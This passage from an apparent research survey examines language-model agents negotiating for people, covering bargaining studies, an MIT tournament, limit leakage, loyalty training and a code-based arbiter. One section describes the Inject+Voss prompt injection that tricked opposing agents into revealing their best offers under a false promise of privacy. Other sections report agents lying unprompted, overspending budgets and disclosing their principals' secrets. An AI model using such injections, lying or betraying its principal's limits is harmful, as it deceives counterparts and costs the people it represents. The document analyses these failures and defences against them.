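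The model that bargained best on price was not always the most profitable seller. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 did well on both margin and number of deals, and made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Someone who judges their agent only by the discounts it wins would overlook the purchases it failed to make.

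More capable models tended to be better at bargaining. Zhu and colleagues had six sizes of Qwen2.5 bargain with each other and with DeepSeek-R1, and the larger ones tended to get better prices as both buyers and sellers. The models' bargaining performance also had a correlation of 0.93 with their scores on a broad test of knowledge. The study covered only a handful of models, but it suggests that a shopper could tell a strong agent from a weak one without a special test of haggling.

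### When a simulated buyer overspends

Every buyer's agent had a budget and was clearly instructed to reject any price above it. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of negotiations in which agents broke this rule ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the smaller Qwen model, with GPT-3.5 at 6.25%. All of the overspending happened with the three budgets below the retail price. If the five budgets were equally common, the smaller Qwen model overspent in about one in five negotiations with those three budgets.

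The lowest budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so the buyer's agent could succeed only by walking away. Weak agents seem to have found that difficult. Some kept haggling after the seller had stated its final price, until the talks reached 30 rounds. Sellers' agents also had trouble walking away. When the buyer had the lowest budget, the smaller Qwen model sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases.

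A generous budget caused different mistakes. When the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models sometimes paid more than the listed price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told not to. The seller then aimed for that figure. Rowan's agent made a similar disclosure in its advertisement, although it ran on a newer and stronger model.

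Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. Part of this gap arises because a buyer who may spend only the seller's cost needs a large discount to buy within budget, so completed deals on small budgets will show larger discounts however hard the agent bargains. But this doesn't explain the dialogues in which agents named their budgets and then paid more than the retail price.

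This matters for the spending caps that shops have begun to offer. An agent that knows the cap may treat it as a price to aim for or mention it to the seller. It would be safer to hide the cap from the agent, have the payment software enforce it and give the agent a lower target. The principal could then set a generous cap for emergencies without paying more for ordinary purchases.

### Would equal access close the gap?

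In Project Deal's formula, a seller with Opus gets $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus pays $2.45 less, so the price when both sides have Opus is only 23 cents higher than when both have Haiku. A Haiku user loses money on price mainly when the counterpart has a better model. Giving everyone the same model would therefore remove most of the price gap that came from the model.

It might also produce more deals, though the extra deals in the all-Opus runs may well be chance. If dgallitelli's counts are right, the two all-Opus runs produced 418 deals in total and the mixed runs 364, a difference of 54. But the two all-Opus runs had the same set-up and still differed by 46 deals, with 186 in the real run and 232 in the other.

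Giving both sides the same model would not make them equally good bargainers. Merchants know their costs and have records of thousands of earlier sales, and they can give their model this information and have it think for longer before each reply. Differences in instructions would also remain, and might matter more once the models were the same. Zhu and colleagues expect a further imbalance, with shoppers using small models on their phones and large merchants using powerful ones in data centres.

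Access to the best agents is also unlikely to stay equal for long, because developers keep releasing better models and whoever switches first has an advantage until others catch up. When Anthropic published the results, four months after the market closed, it already described Opus 4.5 as its former frontier model. A shopper would need to keep upgrading to avoid falling behind, but she would have little reason to pay for upgrades if she couldn't see her losses. A marketplace could solve this by supplying the same agent to both sides, though each side would then have to trust the marketplace not to favour the other.

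Newer models are probably less prone to some of the mistakes that Zhu and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 was already old when they tested it, and the better bargainers in their study tended to make fewer of these mistakes. But o3 and o4-mini bargained well and still went over budget in almost 3% of negotiations, several times as often as GPT-4o-mini. That rate would be too high for an agent that buys groceries every week.

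Frontier models now negotiate about as well as business-school students, according to *PieArena* (2026). In the same tests, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied at rates of about 40%, 34% and 32%. Agents in Project Deal also made things up without anyone asking them to. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. This lie was harmless, but a seller's agent that invents a rival offer could raise the price of a car. Two equally capable agents may therefore reach very different deals if only one is willing to lie.

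## Which negotiating styles win: a tournament of agents

When the same model bargains for both sides, consistent differences in results must come from the instructions. Researchers from MIT and Johns Hopkins University used this to compare negotiating styles in an online tournament in February 2025. Entrants wrote the instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did all the bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analysed 180,098 negotiations, and the journal PNAS published a version of the paper in 2026.

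### How the tournament worked

The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to experienced negotiators. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted agents that haggled with each other over a used table. After the entrants saw how their agents did, 197 people entered a final round with three cases: the price of a used chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. Each wrote a single set of instructions for all three cases, so the same instructions had to work as well for a buyer as for a landlord.

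Every agent met every other agent twice in each case, once on each side of the deal, for a total of 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per case. No agent could do well by drawing weak opponents or the easier role, and playing 392 negotiations per case averaged out much of the luck in any one of them.

The researchers also wanted the agents' behaviour to reflect the entrants' advice rather than GPT-4o-mini's defaults. They began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, because this had made agents follow that advice more closely in pilot tests. They also lowered the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary between runs.

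### Claiming value and creating it

Value claimed is what an agent gains for itself. In the chair case, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell his to the store for $40, so the surplus was $80. At a price of $100 the seller claimed $60 and the buyer $20. If the talks failed, both claimed nothing.

Two agents haggling over a price can only divide the surplus. When a deal covers several issues, they can also increase the surplus if each concedes what matters less to it. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating the rent and the length of the lease. The tenant scores 300 points for a low rent and 100 for a short lease. The landlord scores 300 for a long lease and 100 for a high rent.

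| Agreement | Tenant | Landlord | Value created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Low rent, long lease | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| High rent, short lease | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Value created is the two sides' combined points. Both sides do better if the tenant accepts the long lease in return for the low rent than if they meet halfway. In the tournament's tenancy and job cases, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and received 500 if the talks failed.

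The researchers also measured the counterpart's satisfaction by having AI agents fill in a questionnaire designed for people, which covers fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process. They counted messages too, since a quick deal is worth more than a slow one on the same terms.

### Warm agents closed more deals

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 read each entrant's instructions and scored them from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. The researchers estimated how results changed with each trait while holding the other constant. The table shows the estimated effect of scoring 50 points higher on one trait, and marks effects that were not statistically significant as unclear.

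| Case | Warmth: all talks | Warmth: completed deals | Dominance: all talks | Dominance: completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | unclear | unclear |
| Used chair | +$3 | unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job offer | +112 points | −33 points | unclear | +28 points |
| Tenancy | +226 points | −90 points | unclear | unclear |

Warm agents gained more overall because they closed more deals, although they got the same or worse terms in those deals. Agents reached a deal over the chair 68% of the time on average, and 50 extra points of warmth would have raised that to between 73% and 82%.

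The tenancy negotiations show why closing more deals outweighed the weaker terms. A completed deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side on average and a failed one 500, so an agent that closed ten more deals in every hundred gained about 220 points per negotiation, far more than it lost by settling for 90 points less.

Dominance improved the terms in two of the four cases. The extra $4 on a chair is 5% of the surplus, a difference Anthropic could easily have missed among Project Deal's few hundred sales. So the two studies don't contradict each other about tough instructions.

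Vaccaro and colleagues also conclude that dominance makes talks more likely to fail, but the evidence is thinner. Once they held warmth constant, an agent's own dominance had no clear effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four cases. An additional analysis found that agents facing dominant counterparts made fewer deals in the negotiation over the table, but not in the other three cases. The only other evidence is that dominant agents exchanged more messages and longer talks failed more often. Some agents that seemed to fail because they were dominant may have failed because they were cold.

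Risking a refusal can also be worthwhile, as it was for the Bayesian agents in Qian and Zhu's game. A refusal probably hurt those agents less because the game had several players and they could try again. In the MIT tournament, an agent that drove its counterpart away got nothing more from that sale.

Many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. People who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final. This may be one reason agents agreed on a price 75% of the time for the table but only 68% of the time for the chair in the final, although the final also had different entrants and prices.

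### Most of the measures counted deals

The tournament's figures suggest that an agent created a lot of value mainly by reaching agreement. Vaccaro and colleagues instead take the wide spread in value created as a sign that some agents were much better at finding trades that helped both sides. But when two agents agreed on a job offer, their points typically added up to within about 90 of 4,290, whatever their style. When they failed to agree, they shared 1,000. If 69% of talks had produced 4,290 points and the rest 1,000, the average would have been about 3,270, and the actual average over all talks was 3,267. We can therefore learn little from the tournament about who was good at trades like the low rent for the long lease.

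Satisfaction followed the same pattern. After a chair sale, counterparts' ratings clustered around 5.7, whether the price was good or bad for them. The average over all talks was 4.96, which implies an average of about 3.4 when talks failed.

This narrows the finding about warmth. Warm agents led on points, value created and satisfaction, but all three leads came largely from their counterparts being less likely to walk away.

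### Three sellers of the same chair

An entry called The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its instructions were to lie, bluff and attack its opponent. In one sale it asked $150 for the chair, mocked the buyer's offer of $120 and said it would take $140 or keep the chair. The buyer left to shop at the store. The seller's only alternative was to sell to the store for $40, so its rudeness cost it $80. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

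Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport above all and to ask about the other side's life and wishes, but also to exploit whatever it learned, hide its own limit and open with an extreme offer. It too asked $150, then sympathised with the buyer's tight budget, came down a few dollars at a time and sold the chair for $126, with a small cushion included.

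Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth but only 20 for dominance. It opened at $100 for a chair and thanked the buyer at every turn. The buyer mentioned that the store charged $120, which should have helped the seller, but Mr. Nice Guy cut its price to $90 and eventually settled for $80. That was $46 less than Therapist 2.0 got for the same chair from a different buyer.

The researchers found no sign that warmth and dominance strengthen or weaken each other, so a principal can tell her agent both to be pleasant and to concede slowly.

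### A prompt injection that revealed the other side's offers

Some entrants tried tactics that would hardly work on a person. *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* describes Inject+Voss, an entry by Pungas, who works for the negotiating-software company Pactum. The agent sent its counterpart what looked like a routine request to list its offers, including the best it would make, and falsely assured it that the answer would stay private. If the counterpart complied, Inject+Voss accepted the best offer on the list.

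If the trick failed, the agent fell back on a technique from Chris Voss, who wrote a popular book on negotiation. It answered each offer by asking how it could possibly agree to that, and accepted an offer only after the counterpart had repeated it five times.

In one chair sale, the buyer's agent opened at $100. It answered the request by naming $120 as its final offer, and the seller, Inject+Voss, accepted. The seller took the entire $80 surplus in two messages. The buyer's principal gained nothing, since she could have bought the chair at the store for the same price.

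Pungas noticed that agents tended to honour whatever they had disclosed, probably because a model writes each message as a continuation of the conversation so far, so once it has written down an offer, its later messages are more likely to stay close to that figure. He also found that agents often gave away their limits without any injected instruction.

Pungas won the competition's prize for most value claimed, while Vaccaro and colleagues rank his agent second on that measure, perhaps because they counted different negotiations. The agent came in the bottom 12% on counterparts' satisfaction, which depended heavily on whether there was a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues interpret the low ranking as a sign that exploitation damages the relationship, but it is more likely that the agent's stubborn fallback drove many counterparts away. The buyer who paid $120 may not have known it had lost anything.

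To prevent such tricks, Pungas recommends that the model handle only the language, while ordinary software does the arithmetic and enforces the limits. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) takes a similar approach. Nine language models bargain as shippers and carriers in a simulated freight market, and software checks that their offers stay within the rules.

Such checks would not have helped the buyer of the chair, because her agent paid exactly its limit. She would also have needed to hide the $120 from it and give it a lower target.

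### Preparing out of the counterpart's sight

The overall winner, NegoMate, used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it ranked its goals, judged how much each issue mattered, set a range of acceptable prices and a point at which to walk away, and considered what the other side might want. It then wrote a short plan with an opening position, arguments, concessions and a bottom line. Negotiation textbooks have long recommended this kind of preparation.

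NegoMate's instructions also told it to hide this reasoning from its counterpart. A model writes both its reasoning and its messages as text, so its plan can slip into a message and show the other side how far it is willing to concede. Inject+Voss tried to extract this same information.

NegoMate earned the most points in the job and tenancy cases, came second in satisfaction and third in value created. In one chair sale, it planned to accept no less than $100, although its only alternative was to sell to a store for $40. The buyer opened at $80 and they agreed on $100, which gave NegoMate $60 of the $80 the two sides could split. Setting a floor this far above the real limit protects an agent that tends to concede, but NegoMate would have lost the sale if the buyer had refused to pay more than $95.

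Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, and their makers usually keep the reasoning out of the messages. NegoMate's advantage would probably be smaller against these models.

### Would the same styles win elsewhere?

Entrants chose their own styles instead of being assigned them at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written more careful ones. One entry, called Loser, told its agent only to be the worst negotiator possible. GPT-4.5 scored the agent 0 for both warmth and dominance, and the agent refused to take less than $200 for the chair. Entries like this make cold agents look worse without showing how a competent cold negotiator would do.

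The effects are also small for any single deal. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in the dollars and points that agents earned. An extra $3 on a chair adds up for a firm that sells hundreds of them, but a person selling one chair would hardly notice it.

GPT-4.5 scored the warmth of the agents' instructions, not of their conversations. One of the researchers rated a random fifth of the instructions and largely agreed with its scores. The satisfaction ratings are less reliable. When the researchers compared an AI agent's ratings with those of people who had taken part in 228 other negotiations, the correlation was 0.58, which means the AI's ratings capture about a third of the variation in how people felt. People might be unhappy with a price that GPT-4o-mini accepted without complaint.

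The biggest doubt concerns GPT-4o-mini, which made mistakes that a stronger model would probably avoid. For example, Therapist 2.0's buyer paid $6 more than the store charged for a similar chair. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini consistently leaned towards the buyer, while GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, leaned towards the seller. Every tournament agent played both roles, so this lean did not distort the rankings, but a firm that only sells could get different results from the same instructions.

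*LLM Rationalis?* also suggests why instructions to be warm helped. Active listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of people's strategies and less than 5% of the models'. If newer models also use these strategies so rarely by default, asking for warmth would still change what they do.

Newer models share some of GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that frontier models remain highly susceptible to anchoring, the influence of an earlier number on later judgements, so an extreme opening offer probably still works. It also found that stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, consistently took more from weaker ones. Model strength may matter much more than style. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated car sale, a weak agent acting for the seller gave up more than half of the gap between cost and retail price, while a dominant style won 5% of the surplus in the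 sale of a chair.

Prompt injection still works on newer models. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each, according to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The attackers were trying to hijack agents rather than negotiate a better deal, so the result doesn't show that Pungas's trick would still work.

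The tournament's negotiations were also one-off, with no memory or reputation. Vaccaro and colleagues compare their finding with the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. In those, "nice" computer programs won a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Niceness helped there partly because the same players would meet again, whereas in the MIT tournament it helped because the other side kept negotiating until there was a deal. If agents remembered each other, counterparts might refuse to deal with Inject+Voss, but they might also learn that a warm agent usually gives way.

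The buyer and seller of the chair both had reasonable alternatives and could walk away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude. A small supplier that depends on one large customer has this problem, so the results may not apply well to many of the supplier negotiations that firms already hand to agents.

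Running the tournament again on current models would answer some of these questions. Vaccaro and colleagues promised to release the instructions and transcripts once a journal accepted the paper. Based on their token counts and listed prices, repeating the final round with GPT-4o, a larger version of the model they used, would have cost about $2,000.

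## Bargaining when each side hides its limit

Agents that reveal how much they can pay often end up paying it, as happened in the MIT tournament and in Zhu and colleagues' simulated car sales. Each side would therefore want its agent to hide its limit. But when both do, some deals that would have benefited both sides fail, and even perfect bargaining cannot prevent every such failure.

### Why some good deals fail

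In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer's ceiling is above the seller's floor. Their proof assumes that each side knows only its own limit and that the ceiling may turn out to be above or below the floor. It also assumes that both sides take part willingly and act in their own interest, and that nobody from outside adds money. The proof covers haggling, auctions and neutral intermediaries, so cleverer agents cannot avoid the problem.

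The result holds only if it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knew that any buyer of a certain camera would pay at least $60 and any seller would take $50, a fixed price of $55 would always produce a sale.

A simple auction, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in the same year, shows where the failures come from. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an ask, without seeing each other's figure. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the camera is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100.

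A buyer who bids her full value gets the camera more often, but her bid also pulls up the price. The seller has the opposite problem. If each side chooses its best figure given how the other behaves, one stable outcome is:

bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The camera sells only if the buyer's offer, 2*v*/3 + 1/12, is at least the seller's asking price, 2*c*/3 + 1/4. This simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4, so the camera must be worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller.

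A buyer values the camera at $60 and the seller values it at $45. She bids $48.33 and he asks $55, so there is no sale and they miss out on a combined gain of $15. An honest bid of $60 would have bought the camera for $57.50, but she doesn't know his limit when she bids. Against all the asks she might face, a bid of $60 succeeds about 53% of the time and leaves her $8.75 better off on average when it does, for an expected gain of $4.59. A bid of $48.33 succeeds only 35% of the time but leaves her $17.50 better off on average when it does, for an expected gain of $6.13.

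About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail in this auction, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides together lose only about 16% of the possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average when values are spread evenly in this way.

### Nine models against a rational benchmark

Deals can also fail because the parties bargain badly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measures this with a supply negotiation in which some deal is always worthwhile, so two rational parties would always reach one. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer resells it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the seller considers both equally likely. A retailer with high demand may gain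 by pretending demand is low, because the seller expects less money from a small customer.

In the game-theory benchmark, each side makes its best offer given what it believes about the other, and revises those beliefs after every move. Rational parties would take 1.25 rounds on average. If the retailer opens, they agree at once. If the seller opens, a retailer with high demand accepts, while one with low demand makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts.

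Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against a copy of itself 240 times. The surplus in the table leaves out any cost of delay.

| Model | Rounds to a deal | Share of possible surplus achieved | Deals that lost money for one side | Retailer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 0% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | 94.0% | 0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 84.6% | 36.2% | 39.8% |
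| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.31 | 99.8% | 0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.11 | 99.1% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 2.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 96.1% | 1.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.48 | 89.8% | 20.0% | 52.7% |
| Rational benchmark | 1.25 | 100% | 0% | 45.2% |

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini accounted for 22 of the 24 failures. The agents achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus but took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as the benchmark. Sellers who opened proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between what the two kinds of retailer wanted, so the first offer suited neither.

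The agents' instructions cut the value of a deal for every extra round, by 10% for a patient party and by up to 60% for an impatient one. With these cuts, Liang and Xu put the loss from delay at 21% to 34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. The cuts are the least realistic part of the study, since agents exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test. When they removed the cuts from the instructions, talks between equally patient agents lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the agents achieved almost exactly the same surplus. The extra rounds would matter to a firm whose purchasing manager has to approve every offer.

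### Contracts that lose money

Loss-making contracts are more worrying, because every agent had instructions not to accept one. The agent for one retailer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left a small profit. The retailer would only have broken even by reselling every unit at $60, and some would probably go unsold, so the expected loss was $239. One seller's agent sold 45 units for $900 and said that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

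Such deals made up 6.5% of the total, and 97% of them involved a company's oldest or smallest model. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the MIT tournament, had the highest rate. The two models with the highest rates were the only two that don't reason before they answer, but they were also the oldest, so the study cannot show whether age or the lack of reasoning explains the errors.

Retailers lost money more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30, while a retailer has to estimate how many units it will sell. A program that calculates expected profit would have caught the $2,400 offer, though a real firm would need a decent demand forecast to run it. A spending cap would not have caught it, since a retailer with high demand could sensibly spend more than $2,400.

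### Who gets the surplus

Rational parties divide the surplus according to patience, because whoever minds waiting less can hold out for more. The agents followed this rule only partly. When the retailer was impatient and the seller patient, the retailer got 40% of the surplus, compared with 13% in the benchmark. When the retailer was patient and the seller impatient, the retailer got 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark. Both splits were closer to even than the benchmark, so a principal in a strong position would have gained less than the benchmark share, and one in a weak position would have gained more.

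Models from different companies also divided the surplus differently. Of OpenAI's two newer models, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, which matches what Anthropic found for its own models in Project Deal. But when Liang and Xu paired the three companies' best models with each other, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. A purchasing manager who picks the model that scores highest on general tests could therefore end up with a weak negotiator. To find out, she would have to test it as a buyer against the models her suppliers use.

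### What a disclosed limit costs

Agents in the supply negotiation did not guard their private information closely. A language model classified about half of the retailers' messages as truthfully revealing the level of demand, and 4% or fewer as misrepresenting it. How much a disclosure hurts the side that makes it depends on whether the other side can use it.

Stating a limit does the most harm when the counterpart always exploits it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had agents negotiate refunds, medical bills, deposits and sales for a simulated person. The counterpart was a fixed program that raised its offer step by step, but once the agent stated its limit, the program offered exactly that and stayed there. Liu scored each agreement from 0, for a deal at the limit, to 1, for the best deal an honest and discreet agent could reach. A careful agent that followed fixed rules averaged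 0.70, but it averaged 0.00 when it added one sentence stating its limit.

Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Several were very small and none could reason at length before answering, so stronger agents would probably disclose less. Agents that reached more deals still could not be trusted with each one, because 48% of the agreements across the models broke at least one duty that Liu checked, such as keeping the principal's secrets or getting her approval when the instructions required it.

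Language models are worse than Liu's program at profiting from what they learn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. The agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and each had private priorities. In some negotiations, one or both received a list that ranked the other's priorities as critical, important or flexible.

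The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the list and used it early, but it did not reliably help them. When only the seller's agent had it, the buyer did better than when neither side was informed, and the seller did worse. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty should offer it in return for a higher price, but the agents often moved towards what the counterpart wanted without gaining on what mattered most to themselves.

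Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents name one thing to concede and one to demand before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The first price either side mentioned predicted the outcome much better than the two sides' real priorities did. The set-up may partly explain why the agents bargained so softly. Their walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so almost any deal counted as better than none.

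A leak can still do harm when the counterpart is a language model. In Zhu and colleagues' car sales, sellers aimed for the buyer's budget once the buyer had revealed it. Raising the price towards a single number takes no planning, whereas exploiting a list of priorities means linking a concession on one term to a demand on another. A shopper's spending limit is therefore probably the most dangerous thing her agent can disclose, but if newer models get better at trading across terms, her other preferences will need protection too.

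### How offers reveal a hidden limit

An agent can reveal its limit through the quantities or prices it proposes, even if it never states the limit. In the supply negotiation, retailers that opened the talks asked for 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low, so the seller could infer the retailer's demand from its order.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000. The agent keeps the budget secret with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a fact about a number without revealing the number. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The first increase is $250 and the second is $100, and if each further increase is also 40% of the one before, the offers will level off at about $3,017. The insurer can therefore estimate Alice's limit without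 seeing her budget, and can wait for her offers to approach it.

An agent can also give clues to its limit by replying quickly at first and slowly near the limit, or by no longer improving its offer after a certain round. Someone with records of many past negotiations can train a model to predict the limit from such patterns.

To test this, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. The agent followed a fixed schedule:

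offer = opening + (limit − opening) × (round ÷ last round)^α

The exponent α sets how fast the agent concedes. If α is 1 and an agent that opened at $2,600 offers $2,800 halfway through the talks, its limit is $3,000. Three prediction programs estimated the limit to within $300 in 82% to 83% of cases, against about 10% for someone who always guessed the middle of the range. Real agents concede less regularly than this schedule, so the test probably overstates how easily a counterpart could infer an agent's limit.

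Rani's defence adds a random amount to each offer. The amounts are large in the early rounds and shrink towards the end, and a final check keeps every offer within the budget. The aim is differential privacy, a guarantee that two similar budgets would produce almost the same pattern of offers. For any set of possible offers and any two budgets that are close together:

probability under one budget ≤ e^ε × probability under the other + δ

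The smaller ε and δ are, the less an observer can learn. With ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, any pattern of offers would be at most about 11% more likely under one of the two budgets than under the other.

With the random amounts, the three programs guessed correctly in 33% to 40% of cases, a drop of 43 to 50 percentage points. Successful negotiations fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and talks lasted about 1.43 times as long. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the private limit, which Rani reports as a slight gain in value, though it is a loss for a buyer. On a budget of $3,000, Alice would pay $2,724 instead of $2,670, and she would fail to get insurance more often.

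The protection is also weaker than the drop in accuracy suggests. The three programs had trained only on agents that made no random changes, and an insurer that trained on the new offers would presumably recover some accuracy. The random amounts almost vanish in the last rounds, when the agent is closest to its limit. The final check also lowers any offer above the budget to exactly $3,000, so several offers at that figure would reveal the budget. Rani suggests using a higher, public figure as the cut-off, but the agent could then offer more than Alice has.

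A lower target may be an easier defence, and it would also have helped the buyer of the tournament chair. If Alice tells her agent to stop at $2,800 and ask her before going further, its offers will level off near $2,800, and an observer will learn that figure instead of her budget. She will lose some deals at $2,900 unless she is there to answer.

### Training agents to keep a principal's secrets

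Liu found that neither prompting nor a check written in code did much to improve the one model he tried them on. Another option is to train the model. Developers usually train models to be helpful and honest, which can work against an agent's principal when the other side asks the questions. For example, if a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, the buyer's agent would help the seller most by telling him.

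*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty as control over information in both directions. A loyal agent does not let the counterpart work out facts it could use against the principal, and does not let manipulative messages change the agent's decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at both in the paper's tests. It disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental, and it changed its financial advice after reading fabricated endorsements and false claims of urgency.

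The researchers wrote 10,298 example tasks in six areas, including bargaining, complaints and financial advice, and used 8,161 of them for training. Each bargaining task separates facts the agent needs to share, such as the size of flat a tenant wants, from facts it should protect, such as the most he would pay. Each protected fact has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how much harm its disclosure would do. A second model, which has never seen the protected facts, reads the agent's reply and writes down what it can infer. A judge then scores how much of each fact it recovered, from 0 to 1. The leakage score is the weighted average:

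leakage = sum of (weight × amount recovered) ÷ sum of weights

If the tenant's maximum rent has a weight of 3, his moving date 2 and his liking for the area 1, a reply that reveals only the moving date has a leakage score of 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The judge also rates how far the reply advanced the task, from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is that rating minus half the leakage score. A reply that fully advanced the task but revealed the date would get a reward of 0.83. The training does not encourage silence, because an agent that said nothing would leak nothing but get a reward of 0.

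The model writes several replies to the same message, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average reward more likely. In the training on manipulation, the agent reads a mix of genuine and misleading evidence, then chooses between options. It earns the full reward only if it chooses the option the genuine evidence supports and bases its reasons on that evidence.

Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, had a leakage score of 37% before training, so even the smaller reduction would remove most of it. The trained models also scored up to 11 points higher on task completion and made the right decision under manipulation up to 29 points more often. After training, an even smaller model did no worse on tests of mathematics and of reasoning about stories,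 but Huang and colleagues trained it only once, so luck could have hidden a small decline.

These figures measure what a counterpart can learn from one reply. Each of Alice's three offers would look harmless on this test, but together they point to $3,000. The agents also trained against one fixed opponent, so they may have learned to keep secrets from that particular model. A counterpart that knows the principal's purchase history, as a large shop often does, starts with more information than the training opponent had.

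A loyal agent also has to know which secrets it may keep. Huang and colleagues assume that the principal is legitimate and let the agent withhold only facts that a counterpart could exploit. A buyer's budget clearly qualifies. Disclosing a car's accident history would also weaken the seller's position, but an agent that hides it is helping to cheat the buyer. In Köbis and colleagues' dice experiments, models mostly lied when told to, so it seems risky to train agents to keep secrets without also teaching them this distinction.

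### An arbiter made of ordinary code

Another way to stop agents from giving away a limit is to keep the numbers out of their control. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration of this approach that the IT-services company built. Customers' agents can search and talk to travel companies' agents, but any price they discuss is for information only. To buy, the customer's side sends a request with a private price ceiling to the arbiter, an ordinary program. Each travel company's own software submits a sealed bid with its price floor. The language models on both sides have no say in these figures.

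In the company's example, a customer wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz and will pay up to $1,000. A travel site lists a package at $1,050 but would accept $910. The arbiter first takes the lower of the customer's ceiling and the list price, here $1,000, so that nobody pays more than the list price. Since the floor is below that figure, a deal is possible. The arbiter then chooses the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

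(1,000 − price) × (price − 910)

At $940 the product is 60 × 30, or 1,800. The product is highest at $955, where it is 45 × 45, or 2,025, so that is the price. With a ceiling of $900 there would be no deal. The customer still has to approve the offer before the system holds her money and completes the purchase.

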